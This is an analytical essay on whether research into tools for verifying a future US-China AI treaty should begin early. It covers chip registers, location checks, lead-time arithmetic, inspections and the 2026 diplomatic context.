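# Should research on verifying an AI treaty begin before there is a treaty? The argument from long lead times

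## What the claim says and what an AI agreement would have to check

An international agreement on artificial intelligence would commit governments to limits on how they, and the companies under their authority, build or use the most powerful AI systems. No such treaty exists as of December 2026. Some researchers argue that work on the tools for checking whether a country keeps to an AI agreement should start before governments decide they want one, because the tools take years to invent, test, manufacture and install. A government that waits until it has decided, they say, will have few such tools for years afterwards.

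*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the American research institute RAND, says that investment, pilot projects and deliberate attempts to break verification tools will determine whether states find a few half-formed options or many well-tested ones when they look for ways to verify an agreement.

Verification is any process by which one party to an agreement checks whether another is complying. The verifier is the party that checks, and the inspected party is the one being checked (many papers call it the Prover). In an agreement between two rivals, each would play both roles. A provision is a specific rule in an agreement, such as a limit on how much calculation may be used to train one model. Compute means both the specialised chips that train and run AI systems and the amount of calculation they perform.

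### Why rivals want to check each other, and why they would look at chips

Two states might both fear, for example, an AI system that would help terrorists build a biological weapon. If one stops developing such systems and the other secretly continues, the first gives up the economic and military benefits and still lives with the danger. Baker and colleagues conclude that states may be unwilling to limit their own AI development unless they can trust others to do the same, and that verification could be crucial both to reaching an agreement and to keeping it. They see a similar worry in domestic politics, where lawmakers in the United States and China appeared to retreat from stricter AI rules as each government tried not to fall behind the other.

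This reasoning applies to limits that require states to give up something significant, since states do make promises that nobody can check when they give up little by doing so. In November 2026, by the American account, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. According to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. But that understanding lets both sides keep developing military AI as fast as they can. The missing verification tools matter for provisions that would restrict that development, such as a ceiling on training.

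States could also suddenly want such a provision. Baker and colleagues note that states cooperated deeply and fairly quickly after the Cuban Missile Crisis and the attacks of 11 September 2001, and that after the missile crisis they did so even across the Cold War divide. They suggest that an AI-enabled terrorist attack or a near miss might have a similar effect, but add that even then states might cooperate only if they could verify each other's compliance.

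Most proposals would check compliance through chips. Training an AI model takes data, algorithms and compute. Data and algorithms are files that anyone can copy, hide on a drive and deny having, and no inspector can prove that a copy does not exist. Chips, which supply the compute, are physical objects that an inspector can count. A handful of companies design the leading ones, very few factories can make them, and a frontier training run needs thousands of them working together for months, in buildings that use enough electricity to be noticeable.

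An agreement verified by monitoring chips can also set rules about other things, such as the data that went into a model or the model's score on a safety test. Baker and colleagues argue that much of the verification problem stays the same whatever the rule, because the verifier always has to identify which models, data and code the inspected party used and then run the agreed tests on them. The models, data and code all pass through the chips at some point. If Baker and colleagues are right, much of the research can go ahead before anyone has drafted a treaty, and the case for an early start depends heavily on this point.

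Baker and colleagues consider only activities that use thousands of AI chips for multiple months, partly so that inspectors leave smaller projects alone. But as training methods improve, a developer can reach a given level of ability with less compute, and a fixed threshold then covers less than its drafters intended. Verification cannot fix this, because it can show only that a state followed a technical rule. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that whether the rule reduces the danger needs separate analysis.

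### Four checks, and a simple agreement to try them on

Baker and colleagues divide the verifier's job according to what the inspected party has declared and what it may have left out. That gives four checks:

- The declared models and their outputs came from the process that the inspected party describes.
- The declared models, data and code have the properties that the agreement requires.
- The inspected party can account for the use of its known AI data centres.
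- Nobody has a hidden data centre, or a large scattered collection of chips, that could serve for violations.

Suppose an agreement required only that each state declare every training run that uses more than 10^26 operations, where an operation is one step of arithmetic, such as a multiplication. As an illustration of the scale, if one chip does 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, then 30,000 chips do 1.2 × 10^19 a second and exceed the threshold after about 96 days.

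If a state declares a training run of 2 × 10^26 operations and describes the data, the code and the finished model, the verifier has to establish that the declared process produced that model. Without this check, the state could train a dangerous model and present a harmless one instead, or train for twice as long as it admits. Once the model is in service, the verifier may also want to check that the answers people receive come only from the declared model.

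If an agreement requires only declarations, the verifier has just one property to check, the size of the run. Verification becomes harder when the agreement requires more. Baker and colleagues give the example of a rule under which developers must test future frontier models for how much they widen access to weapons of mass destruction, and must deal with any unmanageable risk before large-scale deployment. The verifier would then have to confirm that the test results are genuine and belong to the right model, without taking a copy of the model, which may be among the most valuable things the inspected party owns. Baker and colleagues treat confidentiality, meaning protection of models, data and code from theft, as a condition that any workable scheme must meet, which is a large part of why an inspector cannot simply ask for the files.

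A known data centre with 100,000 of the chips assumed above can perform roughly 1.3 × 10^27 operations in a year. One declared run of 10^26 uses about 8 per cent of that. The rest of the capacity may be serving customers, or it may be used for eleven undeclared runs of the same size, and an observer outside the building could not tell which. The verifier therefore needs some account of everything the chips did that year, including work that the agreement does not restrict.

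An unreported building could still go undetected. In this example, 30,000 chips in an unknown location would be enough to break the agreement in a little over three months, even if the declarations from every known site were honest. To rule this out, the verifier has to know roughly how many chips exist and where they have gone.

A verifier who can make only three of the four checks has much less than three quarters of the assurance, because a state that means to cheat will choose the route that nobody is watching. Each of the tools under discussion covers only some of the checks. Chip tracking would help find hidden data centres. Monitoring devices added to existing data centres would help establish what known chips are doing, as would attestation, a cryptographically signed statement by a chip about its identity, software or activity. Proofs of training would help establish whether a model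 came from the declared process.

People can do some of the checking as well. Of the six approaches that Baker and colleagues describe, three rely on technology (security features inside chips, devices that intercept the data passing between chips, and sensors that record things like power use) and three on personnel (whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and the work of national intelligence agencies). The personnel approaches could offer some assurance with relatively little preparation, although nobody knows how well they would work against a state that relies on a few loyal accomplices. States will probably be able to circumvent the technical approaches until research and infrastructure have made substantial progress. The argument for an early start therefore applies to the technical approaches, and it would be much weaker if the personnel approaches turned out to be enough.

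These judgments rest on a literature review, 18 expert interviews and the team's own analysis. The working paper had not gone through formal peer review. The judgments are informed opinions about tools, most of which nobody had yet built or tried to break.

### The political position in December 2026

The most visible request for such tools has come from employees of frontier AI companies, more than 1,300 of whom signed a letter to the US government in July 2026. They asked it to support joint work between countries on the technology and institutions needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", meaning development in which AI systems do much of the research. Nearly 1,400 had signed by mid-September, according to Leicht and Singer (2026) in *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?*, an exchange published by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace.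 The signatories reason that companies are close to fully automating AI research, that this would pose serious risks, and that the option to pace the work is a good way to deal with them.

The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank in Washington, was partly persuaded by that reasoning. It found empirical support for rapid progress towards automation, but considered the risks and the remedy much harder to measure and noted that the letter gives no specific justification for any of its claims. It also found the word "pacing" vague enough to cover many different policies. IFP's own version would set thresholds for the riskiest kinds of automated research and give developers that crossed one incentives to move compute and staff towards serving customers or safety work. This would depend heavily on the accounting check, because the verifier would have to distinguish research from work for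 customers inside the same data centre. IFP thinks preparation is worthwhile despite this much uncertainty, and recommends that the US use its AI dialogue with China to prepare verification measures.

Singer calls verification tools essential where trust is scarce, but also calls the science behind them nascent, with open questions about what the technology can do and which tools would help most. Singer sees this as a reason to invest, though one could also read it as a reason to doubt that anybody knows what to build.

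Governments have been much less interested. In September the heads of several AI companies, including Dario Amodei of Anthropic, publicly called for a slower pace. Amodei proposed that independent evaluators work inside the companies with access to models, logs and internal communications. China's foreign ministry dismissed his appeal as "fearmongering", and Leicht observed that Trump had shown no interest in the idea either. Singer suspects that Beijing's reaction was based more on geopolitics than on settled conviction, and that it may change if Chinese companies begin to see evidence of catastrophic risk in their own models.

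The two governments did begin talks that same month. On 24 September, China's commerce ministry announced that the two sides had held their first dialogue on AI within their regular trade consultations (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). A day later, at a summit in Washington, Trump and Xi agreed to continue the dialogue and to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The White House called the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and said the two sides would meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). China welcomed the exchange, but a foreign ministry spokesperson said it wants the United Nations to remain the main channel for governing AI (Xinhua, *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue*, 2026).

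Verification does not seem to have been on the agenda for the November round. On 10 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the talks for Washington, said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command (*US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, The Straits Times, 2026). He also mentioned the direct channel for serious incidents. He did not mention checking limits on each other's AI, which is unsurprising, since the two governments have not agreed on any.

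Trump and Xi then met in Shenzhen, around the Asia-Pacific summit of 18 and 19 November. Trump said afterwards that both men favoured at least minimal safeguards, but the Czech news site iDNES.cz's *Americký prezident Donald Trump se svým čínským protějškem Si Ťin-pchingem hovořil* reports him adding that they had not discussed definitions. The understanding on military AI dates from the same meeting. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that it appeared in no written statement, although a verifier needs a text, preferably one that defines its terms.

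The next session of the dialogue itself was set for 27 November, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, from the Taiwanese news site UDN. It is unclear whether the delegations met that day or, if they did, what they discussed. Three days earlier, in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), Gilad Abiri proposed that the governments next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. A shared duty of that kind would be a provision in the full sense, and enforcing it would require the check on whether declared models have the required properties.

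Few observers expect the talks to get that far soon. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, called an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". Trump has declared that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. Most verification proposals would monitor chips, which are already a source of dispute between the two countries. On 1 December, China's commerce ministry accused Washington of trying to suppress Chinese AI by restricting advanced semiconductors and remote access to overseas computing power, according to Global Times' *China firmly opposes US ‘business risk advisory’*. Any proposal to put monitors on Chinese chips would become part of that dispute. Trump and Xi plan to meet again in Miami on 14 and 15 December. Their countries' trade truce expires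 on 10 January 2027, according to Sky News Arabia's *الصين ترد على تحذير واشنطن لشركاتها قبيل قمة ميامي* (2026).

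## How the argument works: time needed against time available

The talks between Washington and Beijing have so far produced no public request for verification tools. Written out in full, the argument for building them anyway has five premises:

- Governments may come to want an agreement that restricts AI development, perhaps at short notice.
- Rivals will not accept costly restrictions, or keep to them, unless they can check each other.
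- The tools that would let them check do not exist yet, and building them would take longer than governments could wait once they had decided.
- Much of the work can go ahead before anyone knows the terms of the agreement, and doing it early shortens the wait.
- An agreement is likely enough, and the wait harmful enough, to justify the cost.

If all five hold, the work should start now. Lead time is the time from starting work on a tool to having it installed widely enough to support an agreement. A long lead time proves little by itself. A harbour may take ten years to build, but that is no reason to start building one where ships may never come.

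History gives some support to the premise about rivals. *Verification for International AI Governance*, published by Harack, Trager and colleagues in July 2025, pointed out that states did not agree to the Chemical Weapons Convention until they had solved the problem of verifying it, which took decades. But states banned biological weapons without a verification protocol, partly because the great powers thought secret violations were unlikely to seriously threaten their security. Harack and colleagues think states may demand a high degree of certainty about AI because its strategic value could be so great.

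### Being ready for an agreement, or making one more likely

The argument has two versions, because its premises do not settle what verification tools would achieve. In the readiness version, political will comes from somewhere else, such as a disaster, and the tools have to exist when it does. Baker and colleagues' warning that states may find only a few half-formed options fits this version. In the catalyst version, the tools help to create the will. If two leaders would both like to slow down but each expects the other to cheat, both will carry on. If a tool lets them detect cheating, an agreement that neither would have considered becomes worth negotiating. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, suggest that effective verification could be such a catalyst, and Harack and colleagues credit new methods of verifying missiles with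 helping to make the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 possible.

The catalyst version is bolder because it works only if distrust is what holds governments back. At the end of 2026 other obstacles include Trump's objection to international regulation and Beijing's hostility to Amodei's appeal, and better sensors would remove neither. Both reports that mention a catalyst effect also rely on existing political will. Scher and Thiergart assume that the major powers want to coordinate roughly as urgently as the United States responded to the attacks of 11 September 2001. Harack and colleagues write that without political will AI computations will remain largely unverifiable, because somebody has to install the tools in the data centres that matter.

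People also disagree about how strong a conclusion to draw. The stronger view is that no serious agreement is possible until the verification tools exist. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026), a guest commentary, attributes this view to sceptics of a slowdown, who conclude that the United States has no choice but to race in the meantime. The weaker view is that work should start now because an agreement that relied on cruder methods would be more intrusive or easier to cheat on.

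MIRI's *Summary* of Scher and Thiergart's report takes the weaker view that inspectors could begin counting chips in data centres almost immediately, but that verification would be much more secure, and would require less burdensome compromises, if researchers worked out better methods beforehand. MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, has good reason to want an agreement soon, because it believes that powerful AI built under present conditions would most likely kill everyone. The weaker view is easier to defend, and it gives governments no excuse to put off an agreement that inspectors could already check.

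### From the nuclear precedent to estimates in years

Mauricio Baker made an early form of the argument in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023). Baker did most of the research as a contractor for OpenAI's policy team and was later the first author of the RAND working paper. Baker asked whether the worries that shaped negotiations over nuclear inspections, such as lost secrets, high costs and missing legal precedents, would be worse for AI. Baker concluded that states had managed comparable difficulties before and could do so again, given two preparations. Researchers would have to develop chip-checking methods that protect secrets, resist tampering and cost an acceptable amount. States would also have to set up an initial, incomplete verification system, with enough legal authority and precedent that they could close its gaps quickly if political will arose.

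Part of the lead time is institutional. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear sites, at first covered only research and experimental reactors. Its inspections expanded in the 1960s to all the facilities a state declared, and in the 1990s, in many states, to searches for undeclared ones. The United States and the Soviet Union likewise accepted inspections of intermediate-range missiles before long-range ones. Baker found that changes IAEA members could adopt by majority vote came fairly quickly, while those that needed ratification in each country took years longer and still apply less widely.

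The IAEA's experience with secret nuclear facilities complicates the case for starting research early. Its standard agreements did little to find such facilities, and Iraq came close to building a weapon in buildings next to the ones that inspectors visited. The IAEA closed this gap in the 1990s. Experts have offered several explanations for the gap, usually with little evidence: no good methods existed, negotiators thought that wide access for inspectors was politically unacceptable, they expected intelligence agencies to find and report secret sites, and they thought that most states could not manage the whole nuclear fuel cycle alone.

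Earlier research might have closed the gap if the missing methods were the cause, but it would not have fixed the other possible causes, political constraints and errors of judgement. The episode also counts against the view that tools must come first, because states ran the system for about two decades with a serious flaw and repaired much of it once a crisis made them want to. They could move fast partly because the IAEA discovered that it already had powers it had not been using, such as taking environmental samples. Baker would like states to build up roughly this kind of reserve of unused powers for AI.

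Scher and Thiergart asked which verification mechanisms states could introduce quickly if they had the will, and which needed work in advance. They estimated that adding secure monitoring hardware to existing chips would take one to three years, and that making and distributing new chips with stronger security would take two to five. Their answer depends heavily on serial work, meaning steps that must be done in order, which extra money or staff can do little to speed up. For example, a factory must make a chip before anyone can test it, and testing should be finished before a hundred thousand monitoring devices are installed.

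Some entries on the list are urgent however short their lead times, because waiting would cause losses that later spending could not reverse. Keeping track of chips and the companies that make them requires little new technology, but every chip sold without a record will have to be found later. Protecting AI models from theft is also urgent, because once a model has leaked, nobody can be sure of monitoring every copy, and security added after the leak no longer helps.

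Harack and colleagues give the fullest set of judgements. They considered whether states could verify six example agreements if the agreements took effect today, and whether states could do so after five years of serious effort.

| Example agreement | Verifiable today? | After five years of serious effort? |
|---|---|---|
| Share knowledge of AI risks | Yes, with political limitations | Yes, with political limitations |
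| Share specialised AI chips | Yes, with political limitations | Yes, with political limitations |
| Pool resources toward an international goal | Yes | Yes |
| Detect and respond to computational emergencies | No | Maybe |
| Regulate computations in data centres | No | Yes |
| Regulate AI-enabled weapons | Very limited | Limited |

The political limitation is that a state must find the risk of misuse tolerable before it shares its knowledge or chips. Half of the answers do not change in five years, because states already know how to run similar sharing and pooling agreements. The argument for an early start depends mainly on the regulation of data centres, which would include a limit on training.

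These answers rest on expert judgement, formed from a literature review and informal conversations across several fields. Harack and colleagues also made cautious assumptions about the present, for instance that developers could spread a training run across many small data centres and that the rules might cover military and intelligence work. For less sensitive civilian AI, they think methods available in the near term might be workable.

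Harack and colleagues suggest that a crash programme could make a small number of important data centres verifiable in about a year, and that a sturdier system covering more chips would take one to three years of intense effort, so five years is not their estimate of how long the work must take. They add that most of the technology seems to exist already and that the hard part would be the politics and logistics of installing it cooperatively. If so, much of the work cannot be done early, because two states cannot jointly install anything before they have agreed to cooperate. But the estimates assume that some open questions have favourable answers. Both of the main designs in their report need a neutral data centre that each side trusts with its secrets, and they are not sure that anyone can build one. Research could make progress on that question before there is a treaty.

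### A simple model of the wait

A small calculation shows how these quantities fit together. It is an illustration, with round numbers in place of forecasts. Let L be the lead time of a tool, h the head start (the part of the lead time completed before governments decide that they want an agreement), and D the delay that the parties can tolerate after deciding. Then

shortfall = max(0, L − h − D)

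The shortfall is how long governments want the agreement but still cannot verify it after their patience has run out. Suppose that L is equally likely to be one, two or three years, and that D is one year.

| Head start | Shortfall if L = 1 year | If L = 2 years | If L = 3 years | Expected shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 12 months | 24 months | 12 months |
| One year | 0 | 0 | 12 months | 4 months |
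| Two years | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The first year of early work saves eight months on average, the second saves four, and a third would save nothing. Each extra year therefore saves less, and starting even earlier saves nothing once the head start equals the longest lead time anyone thinks plausible minus the tolerable delay.

All this supposes that governments do one day want an agreement. Let p be the probability that they ever seek one, m the months of shortfall that a year of early work saves, v the value of having a working agreement one month sooner, and c the cost of that year's work. The work is worth doing if

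p × m × v > c

If the first year's research costs $50 million and p is 5 per cent, the research saves 0.4 months in expectation (0.05 × 8), and it pays for itself if a month of a working agreement is worth more than $125 million. For the second year, at the same cost, the threshold doubles to $250 million. If p is 0.1 per cent, the first-year threshold rises to $6.25 billion. These calculations somewhat overstate the cost of starting early, because governments that wait will still have to pay for much of the same research if they later want an agreement.

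An early start can be a bad use of money for several reasons. The tool may be quick enough to build after the decision, so that L is no greater than D. An agreement may be too unlikely. The work may go out of date before anyone uses it, or it may suit an agreement that nobody signs. A shortfall may also do little harm because governments have another way of checking in the meantime, which makes v small.

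The formula also treats a year of work before the decision as equal to a year after it, which may overstate the value of early work. Before the decision, a few small teams work with modest budgets and no access to the other side's data centres. Afterwards, two governments can commit much more money and staff. If an early year accomplishes only half as much as a later one, a one-year head start cuts the expected shortfall from twelve months to eight, rather than to the four given by the simple formula. The discount should be smaller for serial work, which extra money and staff cannot speed up much.

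Under the catalyst version, p itself depends on the research, and this can matter more than the months saved. Suppose that an agreement would operate for ten years, less any shortfall, and that one year of early work raises p from 5 to 6 per cent. Reducing the shortfall still adds an expected 0.4 months of a working agreement. The extra percentage point adds about 1.2 months, which is one per cent of the 116 months that remain after a four-month shortfall. Even this small catalyst effect would be worth nearly three times as much as the readiness benefit. The catalyst version is therefore very sensitive to the size of the effect, which its supporters cannot measure. Nobody knows whether it is one percentage point or zero.

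### Inspectors in place of technology

The premise about lead times fails if people can do the checking. AI Frontiers proposes "whole-lab inspection", in which the United States and China would each place inspectors inside the other's leading AI companies, with broad physical access and permission to read internal messages, work logs, code and records of computer use. The companies already collect much of this information for their own purposes. Inspectors could look first at the jobs that use the most compute, ask staff what the jobs were for, and use AI systems to search the logs for suspicious activity. They could also enforce fairly detailed rules, such as a limit on how long AI agents may work without supervision. Because none of this requires new technology, L in the model shrinks to the time it takes to recruit inspectors and let them in, and the shortfall disappears.

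Scher and Thiergart accept much of this. They say physical access can often substitute for technology that does not exist yet, and think states could probably verify many AI agreements even if they needed to very soon. But they worry about how much access this would require. In one of their schemes, inspectors look at the code running on a sample of chips so they can later recognise permitted work from outside, for instance by its power use. The inspectors might have to live on site for a period, with restricted communication to their own country, to prevent them from leaking what they had seen.

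AI Frontiers replies that the secrets are leaking already. Staff move between companies, researchers publish, and a determined state can bribe employees or break into networks. That is plausible for research ideas, but much less reassuring to a military or an intelligence agency, which would be unlikely to let a rival read its files just because the rival may have stolen some of them. The commentary also points to the American and Russian inspectors who counted each other's warheads by hand, but those inspectors saw very little. Baker describes how, under the New START treaty, the host opened the front of a missile and left a soft cover over the contents, so that visitors could count the objects inside without learning how they worked. Whole-lab inspection would reveal the kind of detail that the cover hid.

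Inspectors in a known laboratory also would not see a secret one. To find secret laboratories, AI Frontiers relies on chip makers' sales records, checked against satellite images and electricity use. Scher and Thiergart also favour tracking chips from the factory onwards, but warn that missing chips would be hard to find because they look much like other computers from a distance.

States can therefore get verification sooner if they accept more intrusion, which takes more political will. Early research reduces the will required, and might allow an agreement between two governments that want limits but would never let the other side read their companies' messages. Because states can accept more intrusion instead of waiting for better tools, the claim that tools must come first is wrong, at least for governments frightened enough to accept whole-lab inspection. The case for starting now still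 holds, but the benefit to these governments is smaller, because a month without the tools only makes their agreement more intrusive for that month.

### Research done by AI

Another reason to wait is that AI may soon do much of the research. In *Research acceleration*, published in September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that can do well-defined tasks a skilled researcher would need a few days to finish. OpenAI relied on its own measurements, and people still direct the work. Its next target is an automated AI researcher by March 2028. If it succeeds, design work that takes a year in 2027 might take only a month or two in 2029, and a funder could reasonably ask why anyone should pay to have it done the slower way.

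How much AI can reduce the shortfall depends on how the lead time is split between design and physical work. AI can write and check a chip design, but making the chip still takes months, and technicians still have to visit the data centres. For example, if a tool needs two years of design and one year of manufacture and installation, and the tolerable delay is one year, the shortfall with no head start is 24 months. If AI makes the design work four times as fast, the lead time drops from three years to 18 months and the shortfall to six months. But if manufacture and installation take two years, the same acceleration leaves a shortfall of 18 months, and even instant design would leave 12.

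Trust also takes time to build. Scher and Thiergart note that both sides would need to be confident that none of a shared data centre's many suppliers had planted a weakness in it, which they think might take years of collaboration. If a rival's AI designed a device in a week, that would be unlikely to make a government trust the device more.

Faster research would also make verification a bigger job. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that better training methods cut the compute needed for a given level of ability about threefold each year. A model that took 10,000 leading chips to train in 2022 would have taken only about 1,000 in 2024, so verifiers concerned with that level of ability have to watch ever smaller sites. Automated research could speed up this trend and would also help anyone looking for ways around the monitors. It probably makes sense to leave some software and paper design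 for later and begin with physical trials, chip records and joint vetting, which AI will speed up least.

### What if dangerous systems arrive first?

A five-year project beginning in January 2027 would end in January 2032. Some people close to the technology expect the decisive events before then. The Decoder's *Anthropic co-founder maps out how recursive AI improvement could outpace the humans...* (May 2026) reported Jack Clark's estimates of the chance that an AI system would build its own successor with no human involvement: about 30 per cent by 2027 and roughly 60 per cent by the end of 2028. If an agreement is useful only before that point, then by Clark's estimates a five-year project started now would probably finish too late to be useful, and the money should go to tools that are ready within two years.

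But an agreement may still be useful afterwards. Suppose that a frightening event at the end of 2028 persuades governments to act. A tool that takes five years to develop, begun two years earlier, would need three more. If D, the tolerable delay, is one year, the tool would be two years late, compared with four if nobody had begun. Interim measures could reduce the shortfall further. AI Frontiers suggests that whole-lab inspection might sustain a slowdown for many years while the two countries developed more sophisticated verification. If crude inspections raised D from one year to three, the same tool would arrive just in time. This is a hopeful calculation, since it requires two rivals to accept very intrusive inspections at short notice, and nobody has shown that inspections would sustain a slowdown for that long. Still, it means that a five-year project can be worth starting even on a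 short forecast.

Long forecasts create the opposite difficulty, because five-year lead times are no reason to hurry if the need for a treaty is more than twenty years away. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), the Forecasting Research Institute reported that its median expert expected artificial general intelligence in 2050 and its median superforecaster, a person with a strong forecasting record, expected it in 2047. Both forecasts assume that it arrives before 2100. To meet the definition, an AI had to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every occupation that is mainly non-physical. However, the institute has also said that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

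Under this model, the case for starting now depends on when governments will want an agreement, not just whether they ever will. A tool with a three-year lead time needs a two-year head start if the parties can tolerate a year's delay. Putting off the work from January 2027 to January 2028 therefore matters only if governments decide before January 2030 that they want an agreement. For a tool with a five-year lead time, the date is January 2032. Someone who thinks an agreement is very likely by 2060 but almost impossible before 2032 should support the research eventually, but lead time gives them no reason to fund it this year.

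Few people who hold long timelines can be that sure about the next five years, because governments could want a treaty before artificial general intelligence exists. A system far short of the institute's definition could contribute to the kind of attack or near miss that Baker and colleagues had in mind. The relevant forecast is the chance that some event will frighten both Washington and Beijing into wanting limits by about 2030, and forecasts of general intelligence are a poor guide to that chance.

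## Chip tracking: why the existing stock is the slow part

Chip tracking needs little new technology, so a government could immediately start tracking new chips as they leave the factory. Finding the chips that companies have already sold would take longer, because nobody was recording where they went.

### Building the register

An inventory starts with the chip maker's records of how many chips it has produced and their serial numbers. Server manufacturers, distributors and data-centre owners keep further records as they buy and sell the chips. A government can use these records to work out who should hold each chip. It then requires owners to declare which chips they have and where, and sends inspectors to compare the serial numbers in the racks with the declarations.

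Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a treaty with such a system for MIRI, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. The treaty would ban training runs above 10^24 operations, a hundredth of the threshold in the earlier example. Each state would have 120 days to find every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip, and bring it into a declared site that inspectors can visit. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. By the same deadline, each state would submit a register giving the location, type and number of the chips, their serial numbers where available, and the connections between them. It would update the register at least every 90 days.

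A state would also have to give at least 14 days' notice before anyone moved AI chips, at home or abroad, and the agreement's technical body would have to approve the move. Inspectors could then watch the chips leave and arrive. Without that notice, a state could show inspectors the same chips at two sites. Broken chips would stay on the register until officials had certified their destruction, so nobody could write off a chip, repair it and use it in secret. New chips would enter the system during manufacture, and any factory that inspectors could not monitor would have to stop making them.

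The comparison itself is bookkeeping:

missing chips = chips made or imported − chips exported − chips certified as destroyed − chips confirmed at declared sites

Suppose a country has acquired a million chips and exported none, officials have certified the destruction of 20,000, and inspectors confirm 940,000. The 40,000 unaccounted for are only 4 per cent of the total, but 30,000 were enough to break the 10^26 limit in the earlier example. The records therefore have to be accurate to within a few per cent, which is hard to achieve if officials reconstruct them years later from distributors' invoices.

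Inspectors can check a random sample of chips instead of reading every serial number. If 1 per cent of the entries in a register were false, a sample of 300 would include at least one false entry about 95 per cent of the time (1 − 0.99^300 ≈ 0.95). But sampling tests only whether declared chips are at their listed locations, so it cannot reveal chips in an undeclared building.

### Large sites in days, small ones in years

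Scher and colleagues would register the largest clusters first. The table shows their timetable and how long a cluster of each size would need to reach the draft's limit. The last column extends their figures to the 10^26 threshold. They assume lower-precision arithmetic, which makes each chip about two and a half times as fast as in the earlier example.

| Cluster size (H100s) | On the register by | Time to 10^24 operations | Time to 10^26 operations |
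|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Day 1 | 3 hours | 12 days |
| 10,000 | Day 1 | 1.2 days | 117 days |
| 1,000 | Day 10 | 12 days | 3.2 years |
| 100 | Day 100 | 117 days | 32 years |
| 16 | Year 2 | 2 years | 200 years |

Large sites are easy to find because they use so much power. One H100 draws 700 watts, so a few hundred thousand of them use as much electricity as a small city, and satellites can detect the transmission lines and the waste heat. But a hundred chips fit into a few racks in an ordinary building. The authorities would need sales records, interviews, informants and sometimes sting operations to find them.

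The search time therefore depends heavily on the provision being verified. Under a limit of 10^26 operations, a hidden cluster of 1,000 chips would have to run for more than three years to exceed the limit, so a register of the big sites would be useful within weeks, provided that the state could not link many small clusters together. Under the draft's own limit, 100 chips could exceed the limit in four months, so the search has to include much smaller sites.

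Even the quick entries in this timetable depend on earlier preparation. Scher and colleagues assume that, before the agreement takes effect, authorities are already monitoring clusters above 1,000 H100s and have trained staff and prepared buildings to receive relocated chips. A government that had done none of this would not finish the steps in the first two rows in ten days. Monitoring hardware would also have to wait until somebody is tracking the existing chips. Scher and colleagues are optimistic that technicians could then add it to those chips in one to two years.

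### Finding a chip from the delay in its replies

Location checks would let a verifier test the register between inspections. A trusted server sends the chip a random number. The chip signs it with a secret key stored inside it and sends it back, and the server measures how long this took. A signal in optical fibre covers about 200 km per millisecond. If the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the signal had at most 5 milliseconds in each direction, so the chip is within about 1,000 km of the server. It is probably closer, since cables bend and equipment adds delay. The owner can hold back a reply to make the chip seem further away, but cannot make the signal travel faster. (A cheat with a radio link could gain something, because radio waves cover about 300 km per millisecond, so a cautious verifier would allow for 1,500 km.)

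The result is reliable only if the secret key is well protected. If the owner can copy the key out of the chip, an ordinary computer in Singapore can sign replies for a chip that is now in Shenzhen, and the server will measure the distance to the wrong machine. The random number prevents the owner from preparing answers in advance, but it doesn't stop someone who has the key from signing new ones.

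The server's location also matters. A chip that replies to a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds can't be anywhere in mainland China, but one that replies to a server in Bangkok that quickly could be in southern Yunnan, which is only about 800 km away.

Location checks also work only for chips that respond. A chip that doesn't respond may be broken, switched off or hidden, and an unregistered chip never receives a request. The checks are therefore good for keeping a register up to date but poor at finding chips that were never on it. Scher and colleagues expect tracking through firmware (the software built into a chip) to help against private owners, but warn that owners of existing chips could decline the update and that current chips would probably not withstand a determined state.

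### Why waiting makes the search longer

When sales are growing quickly, even a short delay adds a lot of chips to the search. Suppose, for illustration, that companies sell 1, 2, 4 and 8 million chips in four successive years, that nobody records where they go, and that each chip stays in use for four years. If a register opens at the end of the fourth year, there will be 15 million unrecorded chips to find. If it opens a year later and sales have doubled again, there will be 30 million.

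One might reply that the problem solves itself, because old chips go out of use and new ones soon outnumber them. If the register opens after the fourth year, records every new sale and makes no attempt to find older chips, the stock changes like this:

| Years after the register opens | Share of chips on the register | Chips not on it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 15 million |
| 1 | 53% | 14 million |
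| 2 | 80% | 12 million |
| 3 | 93% | 8 million |
| 4 | 100% | 0 |

After two years the register looks nearly complete, but four fifths of the original unrecorded chips are still in use. Scher and colleagues argue that the danger comes from the absolute number of unmonitored chips, not their share of the total. The older chips would be slower than the new ones, which helps somewhat. Still, a register that relied on replacement alone would have a lead time of four years in this example, and neither money nor AI researchers would shorten it much. A search would shorten it, because most of the 15 million chips would probably turn up quickly in sales records and large data centres, but deliberately hidden chips would be harder to find.

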